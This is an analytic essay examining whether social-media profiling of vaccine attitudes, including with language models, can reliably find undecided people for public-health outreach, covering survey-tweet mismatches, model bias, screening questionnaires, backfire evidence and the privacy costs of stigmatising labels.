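*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared people's tweets with the same people's survey answers. The answers came from the COVID States Project, which had surveyed about 20,000 Americans online in each round since April 2020. Around 14% of respondents volunteered a Twitter username. The researchers removed usernames that obviously did not belong to the respondent, such as @Google, and collected tweets about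 Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines.

For each topic, they sorted the survey answers into pro, anti and neutral. On vaccines, "pro" meant already vaccinated or "extremely likely" to be (43% of respondents), and "anti" meant "extremely unlikely" (14%). Everyone in between, from "somewhat likely" to "somewhat unlikely", counted as neutral (44%). The neutral group is roughly the people that outreach workers would most like to find.

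The researchers then drew a sample with similar numbers of people from each survey position, including both rare and frequent tweeters. They usually took one tweet per person on a topic, which gave them 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets. For each tweet, two of them judged whether its author was pro, anti or neutral and recorded how confident they were, and a third settled disagreements. The study therefore measures how much careful readers can learn from a tweet without software.

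The readers agreed with one another when a tweet was explicit. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Shugars, 2025), a later talk on the study, reports their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For vaccine tweets, agreement was above 0.9 whenever at least one reader was very confident, which was the case for 60% of them. For the rest, it was at most 0.68 and sometimes slightly worse than chance.

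Joseph and colleagues compared the labels with the survey answers after excluding tweets on which either reader had no confidence at all. People who had given pro-vaccine answers almost always received a pro-vaccine label. But recall of neutral answers was near 0% on all four topics. The readers almost never identified a neutral author with confidence, and they mostly used the neutral label for tweets that gave no sign of a position. People who had said in the survey that they were unsure looked like supporters or opponents on Twitter.

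The researchers next left out everyone with a neutral survey answer. Among the rest, the "anti-vaccine" label matched the person's survey answer more than 90% of the time. The "pro-vaccine" label was much less reliable, since about 30% of the people who received it had given an anti-vaccine answer. The labels for views on masks showed the same pattern. About 25% of the people labelled anti-Trump had said in the survey that they supported him.

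These percentages would differ in an ordinary population, because the sample contained similar numbers of supporters and opponents, while the survey found about three supporters for every opponent. A rough correction lowers the share of "pro-vaccine" labels that are wrong from 30% to about 12%. It also lowers the share of "anti-vaccine" labels that are right from 90% to about 75%, because there are more supporters to mistake for opponents. The correction doesn't change recall for the neutral group, because recall doesn't depend on how common a group is.

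### Why the tweets and the answers differed

Timing caused some of the mismatches between tweets and survey answers. The survey asked about vaccines in 2020, while companies were still developing them, but most of the vaccine tweets came after November, when distribution began. Many of these tweets were about getting vaccinated. Some of the people who wrote them had apparently said in the survey that they would refuse, and later changed their minds. In such cases, the reader of the tweet was right about the person's current view, and the survey answer was out of date.

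But changes of mind explain only part of the gap. Joseph and colleagues also looked at people who had answered the survey more than once. Whatever the interval, two survey answers from the same person agreed considerably more often than a tweet and a survey answer did. If changes of mind were the only cause, the two rates should have been similar.

The researchers' other explanation is that people say different things in public. Where tweets and survey answers conflicted, the tweets consistently appeared more liberal, meaning more favourable to masks and vaccines and less favourable to Trump. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, which may have affected what people were willing to post. The researchers also suggest that people tweet once they have made up their minds, while survey respondents are asked for an opinion whether or not they have one. Someone still deciding whether to get vaccinated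 may see no reason to tweet about it, and may expect hostile replies.

*Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stance as a publicly stated evaluation and an attitude as a private one, and argues that the two are related but not identical. On this view, a system can interpret every post correctly and still be wrong about the person's attitude.

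Surveys can also be wrong. Respondents may answer carelessly or give someone else's username, and the rules for sorting answers into three groups are partly arbitrary. Joseph and colleagues do not treat either source as the best measure of opinion. For outreach, however, a recent survey answer has the advantage of addressing the question the health authority wants to ask.

### What this means for finding the undecided

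The people who might benefit most from a conversation about vaccines seem to be the hardest to identify from their posts. This is a serious problem for the proposal, whose main attraction is that it could pick out people who are open to persuasion.

The 2022 system has no label for unsure authors. It discards tweets in which it finds no stance, so it might leave out somebody who writes "I still don't know whether to get it." The "Undecided" profile could therefore contain few of the people who would say in a survey that they were unsure. Weinzierl and Harabagiu did not measure the overlap.

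The result from Joseph and colleagues may not apply to every profiling system. Their readers usually saw one tweet per person on a topic, and a system that pools many posts might detect mixed feelings that a single tweet does not reveal. The COVID-19 vaccines were also new, so opinions were unusually changeable. Tweets about a long-established vaccine might match the posters' survey answers better. The study is still the most direct evidence on this question, and it does not support the assumption that undecided people can be found by reading what they post.

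### Newer models and self-reports

Large language models interpret text much better than the 2022 system did, but even a perfect model would miss a doubt that somebody never posted. Several recent studies have compared these models' inferences with people's own reports, but none concerned vaccines.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 3,511 users of Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. The model reached an F1 score of 0.685 using each person's texts on non-political topics, and 0.75 using political texts. Guessing would give 0.5. Both scores are lower than the 0.80 for the Reddit users, whose party the researchers had inferred from activity in partisan forums. A model can score higher when the "correct" answers are themselves inferred from behaviour, though the sites differ in other ways too. Neither test had a category for people without a clear affiliation, so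 we don't know whether the model could have recognised them.

The model's F1 score was about 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 on those where it was most confident. A health authority could therefore raise precision by contacting only people whom the model classified confidently. But undecided people presumably give weak or conflicting signals, so the confident cases would mostly be people with firm views. Low confidence would not identify the undecided either, for the same reason that Murmuration's middling scores do not.

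Alizadeh and colleagues sorted their survey participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives. The models, which could browse the web, inferred politics less accurately than the other traits. Participants had answered the survey in 2018, years before the models browsed their accounts, so some of the apparent errors may be changes in the participants' views since then.

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test with far richer material than public posts. Eighty American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts gave the researchers their private Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in all, and completed eight questionnaires. The researchers then had ten open reasoning models predict each person's answers from 30 days of their messages.

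Using the better of two methods for searching the messages, the models made predictions that correlated with the adolescents' answers at 0.38 for how often they discussed mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers, all of which leave traces in messages. For the other five questionnaires, including those on feeling supported and comparing oneself with others, correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06, so the predictions hardly distinguished one participant from another. The models often treated a friend's supportive message as evidence that the recipient felt supported, even when the recipient had reported otherwise.

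The predicted scores on a questionnaire about belonging looked accurate, at about 75% of the way to a perfect match on the researchers' measure of closeness, but they were almost no help in identifying who felt more or less connected. A model can get this result by predicting a middling score for everyone. A vaccine-profiling system could likewise estimate a population's average hesitancy well and still be of little use for choosing whom to contact.

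The study was small, its participants were not typical, and stronger models exist. Attitudes to vaccines may also be easier to infer from posts than loneliness is, because people argue about vaccines openly. But people can get vaccinated without feeling comfortable about it, so a post about a second dose is evidence only that the person was vaccinated.

### Unequal error rates

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A system with an overall recall of 70% might find 75% of the undecided in a majority group and only 35% in a minority that makes up an eighth of the undecided. Even if recall and the rate of false flags were the same for every group, precision would be lower in groups where a smaller share of people were undecided. In the invented example, 64% of flags would be correct in a group where 20% of people were undecided, but only 27% in a group where 5% were.

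Dialect can change how language models label a text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English. All 19 were more likely to label the vernacular version angry, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 were more likely to label it toxic. The share they labeled professional in tone was 77 points lower for the vernacular versions. Törnberg did not test stance, but a system that labels dialect as anger might also label a neutral question about a vaccine as hostile.

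A direct test of stance detection found much less bias of this kind. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) had five models label posts as for or against politicians and policies. They measured how much more often a model recognised a given stance in one group's posts than in another's (the gap in recall). The abstract describes significant stereotypes about African American dialect, but the results section reports "very little bias" for dialect, with average gaps of 0.04 to 0.09. The dialect comparison used only 339 tweets that another program had identified as African American English, and all five models are now old.

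The gaps between simple and complex writing were larger, averaging 0.07 to 0.20. In the most extreme case, a model was about 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to legal marijuana when the post was written in simple language. The direction of the bias varied by topic and model, so these results don't show whether plain writers would appear more or less opposed to vaccines than they are. That would have to be measured for each system.

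Errors can also differ by political outlook. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. The human readers in the 2021 study mostly erred in a liberal direction, so they were more likely to mistake people with anti-vaccine views for supporters than the reverse. Outreach based on such labels would tend to overlook people with anti-vaccine views.

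The 2022 system collected only English tweets, so it missed people who post in other languages. Current models can process many languages, but some less accurately than others. On medical questions, *HealMed* (2026) found that one open model, Qwen3-32B, was on average 21.7 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more training material, including English and Spanish. The gap depends heavily on the model, and the best models scored between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Translating posts into English before a model judges them may partly close the gap. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxic posts, this improved results in six of seven languages with little training material. But translation may lose sarcasm and local references, and neither study tested attitudes to vaccines.

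A health authority could easily miss such differences when it checks its system. Törnberg warns that comparing a model's labels with a small hand-labelled sample is unlikely to reveal them. Of the 20,914 political tweets in the collection that Dubreuil and colleagues used, only 1.6% were classed as African American English. At that rate, only about eight of the 500 posts that *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* used to check its model would be in African American English. To find out whether its system misreads one group more than another, the authority would need to deliberately collect many more posts from the smaller groups and ask the people who wrote them what they think.

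## Whether a questionnaire catches the errors

Weinzierl and Harabagiu expect a questionnaire, sent before any intervention, to screen out people whose profiles are wrong. They describe this safeguard in one sentence, without specifying which questionnaire to use, which answers would contradict a profile, or what should happen to people who never reply.

In a careful version of this idea, the inferred profile would decide only who receives the questionnaire. The person's answers would then override the inference wherever the two differed. The woman whose 5G joke the system took literally would answer that she trusts the vaccine, and she would hear nothing more. Nobody would receive a persuasive message based on the inference alone. The questionnaire could also open by explaining how the authority found the person and asking whether it may continue, so that people could refuse at the first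 contact. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap, error-prone screening test with a more accurate one before treating anybody.

### Questionnaires that could serve

One candidate is the survey from which the 2022 system was developed. For *Accepters, fence sitters, or rejecters* (2019), Rossen, Hurlstone and colleagues had 296 Australian parents read an information sheet, give consent and rate 18 statements about childhood vaccines from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements, listed in full in their *Supplemental Materials for "Accepters, fence sitters, or rejecters"* (2018), include "Vaccines have not been adequately tested for safety" and, scored in reverse, "It should be compulsory for all children to be vaccinated". The researchers used the answers to sort the parents into three profiles: accepters (51.8%), fence sitters (23.5%) and rejecters (24.7%).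 Their statistical method also allowed for uncertainty about which profile a parent belonged to, which k-means clustering does not do.

A health authority could ask people how much they agree with these statements instead of using them as search queries. Someone who ticks "strongly disagree" has made their view clear, so software doesn't have to work out whether they were joking.

The fence sitters in the Australian survey mostly agreed that vaccines work, had moderate worries about safety, and wanted parents to be free to decide. But when Rossen and colleagues asked them about vaccinating a future child against 12 diseases, they appeared very likely to do so. A questionnaire that covered only attitudes would therefore fail to screen out many people who don't need persuading, so it should also cover intent.

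The Parent Attitudes about Childhood Vaccines survey (PACV) has stronger evidence behind it. Its 15 questions cover parents' past decisions, their views on safety and effectiveness, and their general attitudes. A hesitant answer usually scores 2, "don't know or not sure" 1, and any other answer 0. The total is converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as hesitant. In *The Relationship Between Parent Attitudes About Childhood Vaccines Survey Scores* (2013), Opel, Taylor and colleagues sent the survey to parents of two-month-old babies in a Seattle health plan and checked the children's vaccination records at 19 months.

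| PACV score | Parents | Children up to date at 19 months | Average share of days behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 263 | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| 50–69 | 33 | 42.4% | 14.5% |
| 70–100 | 14 | 14.3% | 54.9% |

The scores clearly track vaccination across groups, although the highest group is tiny and the researchers chose the three bands after seeing the data. The scores are much less reliable for decisions about one family. Using a score of 50 to predict which children would fall behind would have been right for 220 of the 310 children (71%), while predicting that every child would be up to date would have been right for 205 (66%). Of the 105 children who did fall behind, 74 had parents who scored below 50.

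This is a demanding test for an attitude scale, because some of those parents may have had no doubts and simply missed appointments. The PACV appears stable as a measure of attitude. When 220 parents filled it in again eight weeks later, only eight had crossed the cut-off.

Parents with different attitudes can still get the same total score. A parent who answers "not sure" to everything scores 50, and so does one with firm doubts about half the questions and none about the rest. The 2022 system had a similar problem, since a zero could mean either silence or ambivalence. With a questionnaire, however, the authority could tell the parents apart by looking at their individual answers.

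A five-question version, the PACV-5, would suit a message to a stranger better. *Using positive imagination to reduce negativity in information processing and hesitant attitudes*, a trial with parents in Hong Kong, used an adapted form. The questions cover trust in vaccine information, preference for immunity through infection, preference for fewer vaccinations at once, worries about safety, and overall hesitancy. The trial report cites earlier evidence that the short scale predicts whether children are up to date on vaccinations. *External validation of the parental attitude about childhood vaccination scale* found that the PACV performs well whatever language parents use, which would help with people an English-only system misses.

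The PACV mainly measures how hesitant a parent is. Outreach by profile also requires knowing why, and the 5C scale is better suited to that. Betsch, Schmid and colleagues designed it to measure five influences on vaccination (*Beyond confidence*, 2018): confidence, complacency, constraints (practical and psychological obstacles), calculation (how much a person weighs up information) and collective responsibility (willingness to protect others).

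The scale has a 15-question and a five-question form. *Determinants of university students' COVID-19 vaccination intentions and behavior* used the short form, in which participants rated statements such as "Everyday stress prevents me from getting vaccinated against COVID-19" from 1 to 7. *Changes in attitudes to vaccination as a result of the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the long form has three statements for each influence, and the average of their ratings is the score for that influence. Betsch and colleagues deliberately provide no total score because they do not think a single trait underlies all five influences. In their comparison of seven scales, the 5C was consistently among the best and explained 20% to 40% of the variation in whether people had received particular vaccines. But they measured attitudes and vaccination at the same time, so their results do not show that the answers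 predict what people will do later.

The WHO's Behavioural and Social Drivers survey, launched in 2022, also covers practical obstacles. Countries can choose questions to suit their circumstances, though the survey's designers suggest keeping at least five key indicators. *Development and validation of the Vaccine Barriers Assessment Tool* (Kaufman, Tuckerman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey is intended mainly for low- and middle-income countries and that its formal validation had not yet been published.

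Kaufman and colleagues built a similar tool for Australia, with a six-question and a 15-question form, and compared 156 parents' answers with later entries in the national vaccination register. On a measure where 0 means the answers don't help predict vaccination, the short form scored 0.113, the long form 0.135 and the PACV 0.088. The researchers chose the final questions partly by looking at the same 156 families, so the comparison favours their tool. They were still working on a scoring system, so an authority would have no cut-off to apply. The tool's questions about access could still identify people with practical obstacles, for which the 2022 system had no framings.

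None of these questionnaires sorts people into the nine profiles. An authority could assemble one that did, perhaps using the 5C's complacency questions to check the "Demotivated" label and Rossen's four statements about freedom of choice to check the "Mandate Debaters" label. Someone would have to test the combination before using it to overrule an inferred profile.

### Putting the flagged users through the filter

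In the invented example of 100,000 users, the system flagged 16,000 people as undecided, and 7,000 of them were. Suppose the authority sends all 16,000 a questionnaire to filter out the errors. Assume that 20% reply and that the questionnaire correctly classifies 85% of those who do.

| | Undecided | Others | Precision | Share of all 10,000 undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 7,000 | 9,000 | 44% | 70% |
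| Reply to the questionnaire | 1,400 | 1,800 | 44% | 14% |
| Pass the filter | 1,190 | 270 | 82% | 12% |
| Pass, if the undecided reply at half the rate | 595 | 270 | 69% | 6% |

The filter reduces the number of people who would receive a message meant for somebody else from 9,000 to 270, but it also reduces the share of undecided people the campaign reaches from 70% to 12%.

A formula shows which assumptions matter. If *a* is the share of replies that the questionnaire classifies correctly, and odds are the number of undecided people divided by the number of others, then

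odds after the filter = odds before × (reply rate of the undecided / reply rate of others) × *a* / (1 − *a*)

Here the odds start at 7,000 / 9,000, or 0.78. An accuracy of 85% multiplies them by 5.7, to 4.4, which is a precision of 82%. Precision depends on the questionnaire's accuracy and on whether the undecided are as willing to reply as everyone else. With an accuracy of 70% and equal reply rates, precision would be 64%. The overall reply rate doesn't affect precision, but it does affect reach. If only 2% of each group replied, precision would still be 82%, but the campaign would reach about 1% of the undecided.

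All this assumes that the authority writes only to people who reply and pass. Weinzierl and Harabagiu write that questionnaires would "filter out" incorrect profiles, which could also mean that the authority removes only people whose answers contradict their profile and writes to everyone else. The 12,800 people who never replied would then get the message too. Of the 14,260 recipients, 6,790 would be undecided, a precision of 48%, which is about four percentage points higher than with the unchecked profiles. Whether the questionnaire protects people therefore depends heavily on how the authority treats those who don't reply, which the proposal doesn't specify.

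### Who replies

A reply rate of 20% may be optimistic. Opel and colleagues got replies from 50.5% of the parents they wrote to, but those parents belonged to the health plan behind the study, received two dollars with the survey, and got a reminder and a second copy if they didn't respond. A social media user who gets an unexpected message from a health department has less reason to answer.

Even people who volunteer for a study may not answer all its questions. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2019), in *Human Values and Attitudes towards Vaccination in Social Media*, studied Italians who had agreed to share their "likes" through a Facebook app. Of the 1,777 who had liked a page about vaccines, 1,232 completed a survey on political values, but only 128 completed one on moral values and 116 one on personality. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot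 Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, paid parents the equivalent of 18 dollars an hour. About a week after the first survey, 1,096 of the 1,297 parents in the trial answered its main question, and 893 were still answering 45 days after that. More parents in the groups assigned to talk to a chatbot opened the second survey but left before reaching the main question, so a conversational filter might lose more people than a short list of questions.

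How often undecided people reply compared with others is harder to establish, because researchers seldom know the views of those who don't answer. Opel and colleagues name response bias as a limitation of their study for this reason. Differences in trust give some reason to expect a gap in reply rates. In the Italian study, people who liked anti-vaccine pages trusted the national government, the president and the European Union less than people who liked pro-vaccine pages. The Australian rejecters suspected the institutions that provide vaccines of hiding information. If a health authority sent the questionnaire, many such people would distrust the sender.

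In one survey for the Australian tool, Kaufman and colleagues found that 14% of parents had major concerns about vaccines or had delayed or refused them. The figure was 8% in a later survey, which required parents to give the researchers access to their child's vaccination record. Recruitment could explain the difference by itself, because the researchers had tried to recruit more hesitant parents for the earlier survey and set no such target for the later one. But the record requirement may also have put off hesitant parents.

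However, people with doubts about vaccines evidently will answer questions about them in some circumstances. Almost half of the parents who answered Rossen's survey were fence sitters or rejecters, a far higher share than in the Australian population. A university had posted an open invitation on parenting sites they already used, and some may have welcomed the chance to be heard. The same people might react very differently to a government department that had picked them out individually. Somebody who is merely unsure may also have less to say than a supporter or an opponent, and so be the least likely of the three to reply.

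### What the filter leaves as it was

A questionnaire can only correct the labels of people who receive it. In the example, a questionnaire sent only to flagged users would not reach the 3,000 undecided people the system missed.

The 12,800 people who don't reply, whether they ignored the message or never saw it, remain labelled "undecided" unless the authority deletes the label or the records.

The authority collects the posts, infers the attitudes and stores the results for all 100,000 people before it sends the questionnaire. Only the 16,000 flagged users receive it, and only 3,200 answer. Consent at this stage can cover the tailored message and perhaps further storage of the profile, but not the profiling itself. The 84,000 unflagged users never get the opportunity to object.

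The questionnaire may also reveal the profiling. A person who receives five questions about vaccines from a health department will probably wonder why. If the department explains that software read their tweets and judged them undecided, some recipients will be alarmed, and 9,000 of the 16,000 will learn that the judgement was wrong. If it gives no explanation, or a vague one about "selected residents", it cannot claim informed consent, because people would not know that they had been profiled. An honest explanation may lower the reply rate, but the department has to accept that risk if it wants the ethical benefit of asking.

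The fence sitters and rejecters in the Australian survey placed more moral weight on personal liberty than the accepters did. Rossen and colleagues therefore warn that coercive policies, such as withholding payments from parents of unvaccinated children, could backfire with ambivalent parents. They did not study profiling, but people who place more weight on liberty may well resent it.

Asking people about vaccination could change what they do. Psychologists have found in other settings that asking people about a future action sometimes makes them slightly more likely to take it, which they call the question-behaviour effect. If this held for vaccination, the questionnaire would be a small intervention, and the authority would be delivering it to thousands of people before applying any filter. Trials of vaccine messages usually can't detect this effect, because that would require a comparison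 group that nobody had questioned. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, for example, every parent answered the PACV-5 and rated possible reasons for not vaccinating, including the parents who then received no message.

A questionnaire could also spread false claims about vaccines. Several of Rossen's 18 statements are false, including "Vaccines cause the diseases they are supposed to prevent". A second scale in the same survey covered 14 vaccine myths, including the idea that polio vaccines cause HIV/AIDS. Parents on a forum where such claims circulate have probably seen them before, but a health department that sent the list to 16,000 people would introduce some recipients to rumours they had never heard, under its own letterhead. It is unknown whether this would do measurable harm, but the department could avoid most of the risk by using the PACV-5 or the 5C instead.

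### What the profile adds to the questionnaire

The questionnaire can catch the profile's errors only if people's answers are accurate enough to overrule the profile. But if they are that accurate, the authority could ask everyone and skip the profiling. Whether or not the answers are accurate enough, the profile seems to contribute little more than a list of people to contact.

The proponents' best reply is that a good contact list makes it easier to find undecided people, who are a minority and would take many surveys to find at random. Rossen's team faced this problem with outright rejecters, who they estimated made up at most 3% of Australian parents. Finding the 74 in their sample by random selection would have meant surveying at least 2,500 people, most of them accepters. The saving in the invented example, with the same reply rates and the same questionnaire, is as follows.

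| Who receives the questionnaire | Sent | Undecided who pass | Others who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users flagged by the system | 16,000 | 1,190 | 270 | 82% |
| Users chosen at random | 16,000 | 272 | 432 | 39% |
| All users | 100,000 | 1,700 | 2,700 | 39% |

With profiling, the authority sends about 13 questionnaires for each undecided person it finds, compared with about 59 without it. Profiling also spares 84,000 people a message they may not want. This could matter more than the savings on postage, particularly as platforms restrict automated messages.

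However, asking everyone finds more of the undecided, 1,700 against 1,190, because it includes the people the system missed. It also wrongly selects more people who are not undecided, but a second questionnaire could remove most of them. If everyone selected by the first questionnaire answered the second, and the second was equally accurate and made independent errors, 1,445 undecided people and 405 others would remain, a precision of 78%. That is close to the result with profiling, and nobody's posts would be read. The choice is then between bothering 100,000 people with a few questions and analysing the posts of 100,000 people in order to bother only 16,000. Some people would prefer to have their posts analysed, but the authority would have to ask people to find out who they are.

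The saving also disappears if the system flags only 10% of the undecided and 10% of everyone else, because the people it flags are then no more likely to be undecided than people picked at random. So the proponents' reply holds only if posts reveal indecision reasonably well, and Joseph and colleagues' comparison of tweets with survey answers suggests that they may not.

Rossen's team found a cheaper way to reach rejecters without surveying thousands of accepters. They asked parenting and vaccination forums to post an advertisement for a study on "Attitudes to Vaccinations", and six forums and Facebook pages agreed. Rejecters made up about a quarter of the parents who responded, at least eight times their share of the population, and the researchers did not have to infer anyone's attitudes. The method is limited as outreach because it produced 296 responses in about eight months, all from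 volunteers, and people who avoid such forums would never see the invitation. Profiling covers far more people, but a system labelled the 805,336 users in the 2022 study, and nobody knows how many of them would have answered a questionnaire.

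## What profiling can cost the people profiled

Weinzierl and Harabagiu call the downside of a mistaken profile "minimal" because they expect the users to be public-health practitioners. Whether they are right depends on the kind of mistake. The software can label a supporter of vaccination a doubter, miss a doubter, or attribute the wrong doubts to someone. Even an accurate profile can do damage if it reaches an employer or a propagandist.

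### Supporters whom the system treats as doubters

The woman whose 5G joke the software classified as sincere might receive a leaflet explaining that vaccines contain no microchips. She would probably laugh or feel slightly insulted, then throw it away. Most vaccine supporters misclassified this way would likely suffer no further harm.

Like a questionnaire, a message can introduce a myth to someone who has never heard it. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to counter health misinformation, cites research suggesting that corrective messages may do more harm than good for people who have not encountered the misinformation. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, describe the evidence on unfamiliar myths as mixed at best. But vaccination supporters have little to gain from a correction, so even a small harm could outweigh the benefit.

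The risk is greater if the authority uses public posts instead of private messages. When researchers advertised COVID-19 vaccination on Facebook to parents aged 25 to 40, most comments were hostile to the vaccine, according to *The Use of Travel as an Appeal to Motivate Millennial Parents*. In 2018 a South African vaccination centre invited people on its Facebook page to take a survey about the HPV vaccine. *Misinformation Drives Low Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Coverage in South African Girls* reports that within two days opponents had called for a boycott and posted links to misinformation, and the page's administrator had to delete their posts and block replies. A vaccine supporter who opened a post like this would see arguments against vaccines that would not appear in a leaflet.

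### Doubters whom the system overlooks

If the software mislabels someone who doubts vaccines as a supporter, that person gets no message. They lose nothing if the alternative was no outreach at all, but they do lose out if the authority paid for the profiling by cutting a campaign that would have reached everybody.

Hearing only from opponents of vaccination can also do harm. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, by Schmid and Betsch, describes six experiments in which leaving a science denier unanswered worsened the audience's attitudes and intentions towards behaviours such as vaccination. Giving the facts and exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques both helped. The experiments concerned public debates, so they are only indirect evidence about people a campaign skips.

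An authority would hardly notice these errors. A supporter who is sent an irritating leaflet by mistake can complain, but a doubter who is wrongly left out does not know that they missed anything. If the system recognises doubt less well in some groups than in others, those groups would also bear most of the loss. *Scientific challenges for precision public health* (Kee and Taylor-Robinson, 2020) reports the broader criticism that fitting prevention to individuals may widen inequalities and divert money from the social causes of ill health. For example, if paying for targeted messages meant closing a mobile clinic, a family without a car would lose more from the closure than from missing a message.

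### Doubters who get the wrong message

The fear that a badly chosen message can "backfire", leaving people less willing to vaccinate than no message would, comes in large part from *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014). In 2011, they surveyed a nationally representative panel of 1,759 American parents about their attitudes to vaccines. About twelve days later, they randomly assigned each parent either one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or a control text about feeding birds. They took most of the messages' wording from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

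The table gives the researchers' estimates for the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes.

| Message | Strongly agree that some vaccines cause autism | Think serious MMR side effects very likely | Very likely to give MMR to a future child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeding (control) | 8.9% | 7.7% | 70% |
| Correction of the autism claim | 5.1% | no clear change | 45% |
| Facts about the diseases | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
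| Pictures of sick children | 12.6% | no clear change | no clear change |
| A mother's story about her baby's measles | no clear change | 13.8% | no clear change |

The correction persuaded parents that vaccines do not cause autism, but it made these parents much less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and his co-authors suggest that the parents defended their attitude by thinking of other concerns.

These parents were not committed opponents of vaccination. Their average attitude was 3.0, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5, and most of those who read about birds intended to vaccinate. They resemble the people profile-based outreach would try to find. Few of them strongly believed the autism claim, so for many the correction addressed a worry that was not their main one. Outreach could miss a parent's main worry in the same way if the profile gave the wrong reason for their hesitancy.

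Later experiments have mostly failed to find such an effect. One of the better pieces of evidence for it was a 2017 study of 120 people, in which a list of vaccine myths and facts appeared to strengthen false beliefs a week later. Ecker and colleagues repeated that study with the same materials and 380 people in the UK, testing them straight after reading and again after seven days. They added a version that listed ten myths, labelled as myths, without any facts, because theory suggested it was the most likely to backfire. None of the messages increased misconceptions at either point, and the list of myths and facts reduced them.

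Ecker's team also asked seven questions about each outcome, because single questions are often unreliable and can produce an apparent backfire. The 2014 trial relied on one question per outcome, which is a reason to put less weight on its result, though the result could still be right.

Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) describes a randomised University of Pennsylvania experiment, published that year, which tested three formats for corrections on 892 American adults with concerns about vaccine safety. One group read a myth followed by a fact, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility and then a statement that there is no evidence for this. Another read a fact, the myth and a further fact. A third read only facts, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants whether they intended to get vaccinated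 or boosted.

None of the formats backfired. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* reports that stating the myth and then a fact strengthened booster intentions among the 361 people who had already received at least two doses. The other formats made no significant difference to them, and no format changed the intentions of the 531 people who had received one dose or none and so had not completed the first course. Penn Medicine's summary that hesitant people became more likely to consider the shot is therefore too generous.

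The experiment was also a weak test for backfire among those 531 people, because many of them were probably as unwilling as the scale allowed even without the messages. Of the 531, 65% said they had no intention of getting a dose in the next year. Only about 186 expressed any intention, and they were spread over four groups. The researchers caution against dismissing the possibility of harm and want trials that repeat the messages and follow people for longer.

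Still, backfire appears to be rare. Two earlier reviews cited in *From emergence to amplification* found no sign of it. Even frightening messages seldom backfire. Of the 38 studies in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* that measured intention to vaccinate, 18 found an increase and four found a negligible or negative effect. A person who gets the wrong message will most likely ignore it and keep the same doubts.

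A rare effect can still matter when the benefit is small. In the invented example, the system flagged 7,000 undecided people and 9,000 others. Suppose the authority writes to all of them, and the message persuades a share *g* of the undecided to get vaccinated but puts off a share *h* of the others. The campaign then loses more vaccinations than it gains if

*h* > (7,000 / 9,000) × *g* = 0.78*g*

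If the message persuaded 1% of the 7,000 undecided people, or 70 people, putting off 0.78% of the 9,000 others would cancel the gain. The Pennsylvania experiment had roughly 220 people in each group, too few to detect a change that small. The real break-even point would be somewhat higher, because many of the 9,000 would already be vaccinated and could only turn down later doses.

### Labels that follow people around

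The 2022 system labeled 64,728 people "Misinformers" or "Conspirators". "Conspirator" is wrong even for those who fit the profile, because it means someone who takes part in a conspiracy, not someone who believes in one. "Misinformer" describes what people posted but suggests bad intent, and a frightened parent who has retweeted two false claims could get the same label as someone who spreads them for a living. If one label in ten were wrong, nearly 6,500 people would be mislabeled.

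Such labels could affect how professionals treat people. A nurse who saw "Conspirator" next to a patient's name might take the patient's report of a side effect less seriously. The label also suggests a fixed trait, although most people's false beliefs about vaccines seem to be weak. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Uncertainty Around Vaccine Myths Among U.S. Adults Suggests Opportunities to Counter Misinformation* reports a poll in which fewer than one in ten American adults firmly believed any of the myths they were asked about.

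Weinzierl and Harabagiu undertook to share only the tweets' identification numbers and annotations. This keeps the tweets' text out of the shared file but does not make the people who wrote them anonymous, because anyone can use the number to find a tweet that is still public and see the username. Sharing the hand-labelled tweets would expose far fewer people than sharing all the profiles, but anyone who looked up the tweets could link each account to a stance and collect more of its posts to build a fuller profile. A username that hides someone's real name gives limited protection, since the AI agents in the study by Lermen and colleagues identified forum users cheaply.

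Deleting a tweet protects the user only in part. The tweet can no longer be retrieved by its ID number, but earlier users of the data may have kept a copy, and a profile calculated from the tweet does not change unless someone recalculates it. The two researchers foresee such changes but describe no way of updating the profiles. Yet opinions of the COVID-19 vaccines changed quickly, which helps explain why Joseph and colleagues found tweets that contradicted users' earlier survey answers. A user whom the system labeled a "Conspirator" based on posts from 2020 might have been vaccinated for years.

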